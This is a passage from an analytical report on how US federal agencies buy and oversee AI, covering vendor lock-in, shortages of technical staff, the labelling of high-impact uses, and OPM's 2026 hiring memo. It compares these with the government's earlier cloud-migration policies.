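Civilian agencies have also shown that they can stop using AI systems they have acquired. They have since retired three of the 13 acquisitions in GAO's study. Veterans Affairs dropped a system that scanned survey responses for signs of suicide risk after deciding that the improvement was too small to justify the cost. FEMA retired its planning tool and another that assessed storm damage from aerial images. OneGov's renewal terms were also much milder than the bills that followed Microsoft's free year.

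An agency that tests its tools will need less work to change suppliers. In an invented example, an agency has 40 tools running on one company's model. To change models, it needs 60 hours per tool to adjust the instructions and 25 hours to rerun its tests, or 3,400 hours in all. If it had no tests, it would need another 100 hours per tool to write them, for a total of 7,400 hours. GSA has such tests for the models it offers other agencies on its USAi platform, and it also uses them to judge whether a new version is worth a higher price.

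So far the record does not support this prediction, at least for assistants that staff use in a separate window. It could still come true as agencies connect AI to their other systems. A US official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no access to the official's inbox and no way to build agents, so four hours of work there would take 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. Those limits frustrate users but keep the tool easy to replace. The next test will come when the OneGov discounts expire in late 2028 and early 2029.

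### Risk will fall to agencies that lack the staff to judge it

Officials at all four agencies in GAO's study, and at the Commerce Department, said they had too little access to data scientists, software engineers and other experts. At Veterans Affairs, the team buying AI to help assess benefit claims struggled to write criteria for choosing between vendors. At CISA, the cybersecurity agency, officials buying a tool to detect unusual network activity reported delays for the same reason. Officials at all the agencies told GAO they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

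Hiring has not filled the gap. The government advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills in 2024, after President Biden ordered a recruitment drive. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its study in April 2026, it advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Some of the people hired in 2024 were probably among the first to lose their jobs in the 2025 staff cuts, because employees on probation are easier to dismiss. Where agencies reported who built the AI they used, contractors were involved in 72% of cases, so agencies need people who can check contractors' work.

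The agencies must also decide which uses are risky enough to need the safeguards. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had flagged about 207 of these under Biden's rules. They kept an equivalent label on 175 and downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Two parts of Homeland Security read that phrase differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement used it to take tools out of the high-impact category, while Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label on tools whose output was not the sole basis for a decision.

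In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that using AI to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer or analyse hiring figures is usually not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, said the memo was for agencies that had been "overly cautious".

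The reasoning depends on how much the official reads. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, and the AI summarizes their applications and recommends 40. An official who spends 15 minutes on each of the 40 can review them independently in 10 hours. The other 360 are rejected solely on the AI's recommendation, because nobody has read their applications. Reading those would take another 90 hours. Under OPM's advice, the agency could decide that the tool was not high-impact and use it this way without testing it for errors or bias.

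Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the memo's clear instructions but called its treatment of applicant evaluations the "most striking example" of the problem. A tool's summary or recommendation can strongly influence a hiring decision even when the safeguards don't cover the tool. OPM reminded agencies that the high-impact label does not bar them from using a tool.

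Two months later Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT security at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contractors. According to Will, Rojas proposed giving AI agents minimal privileges and letting them run without a person only where the agency has a sound risk framework, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. That would limit the damage an agent can do, but it would not catch wrong decisions an agent makes within its permissions. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, defended human review at the same event.

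Rojas was speaking for himself, and he also called for national regulation of AI. But if his department lacks reviewers, it cannot rely on OPM's reasoning that AI is exempt because an official reviews its work. It would then have to test the tool as high-impact, which also takes staff.

Defenders of the AI rules can answer that the rules began with far more protection than Cloud First, including the duty to stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. Across two very different administrations, 85% of flagged uses kept their label, which suggests that many officials apply the category in good faith. Some agencies, including the Army and Veterans Affairs, also refused poor products. But each of these advantages depends on officials recognizing a risk, which takes expertise that the agencies told GAO they lack.

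The evidence supports this prediction, but it concerns staffing and labels, so it does not show how much harm has followed. Brookings mentions well-publicized failures in the Netherlands and Australia that caused financial and psychological hardship and, in the Dutch case, helped bring down the government.

### The order will be rewritten around security, buying and skills

Eight and a half years passed between Cloud First and the final version of Cloud Smart. In December 2026, OMB's AI memos were 20 months old and the Pentagon's strategy was 11 months old, so it was too early to expect a rewrite of either.

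Presidents also replace AI orders for reasons unrelated to how well the orders work. Biden issued his main AI order in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. OMB then kept many of its structures, including the Chief AI Officers and the inventories. A rewrite would support the prediction only if it responded to stalled adoption by adding reviewers, better contracts or training.

Some of the material for that kind of rewrite already exists. Brookings recommends career paths for technical staff, simpler procurement and steadier funding, which overlap heavily with the subjects OMB organized Cloud Smart around. During the quarrel with Anthropic, Trump's June 2026 memorandum changed buying rules to avoid dependence on single vendors. OPM's hiring memo takes the opposite approach, encouraging more AI use by requiring checks on fewer uses.

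OMB may never need such a rewrite, because its first AI memos covered security, buying and training. If so, the memos already resemble Cloud Smart, and the prediction rests on a false comparison with Cloud First. This objection is good for civilian agencies but weaker for the Pentagon, where Hegseth set deadlines for using AI and listed testing among the obstacles to remove. His strategy is therefore the better test of the prediction.

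A rewrite would also need evidence about what went wrong, and agencies are not keeping it. None of the four agencies in GAO's study required staff to record what they learned from buying AI. Veterans Affairs recorded no lessons from the suicide-risk system it dropped, although it has several other AI projects on suicide prevention. FEMA officials found that their damage-assessment model performed poorly at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problems, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not have known. All four agencies agreed to change their policies, and Homeland Security planned to do so by July 2026.

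It is too early to judge this prediction. GAO published its second audit of cloud migration nearly four years after Cloud First, and a comparable AI audit on the same schedule would appear in early 2029. A new president takes office that January, which will make it harder to tell whether experience or politics prompted any rewrite of the AI directives.
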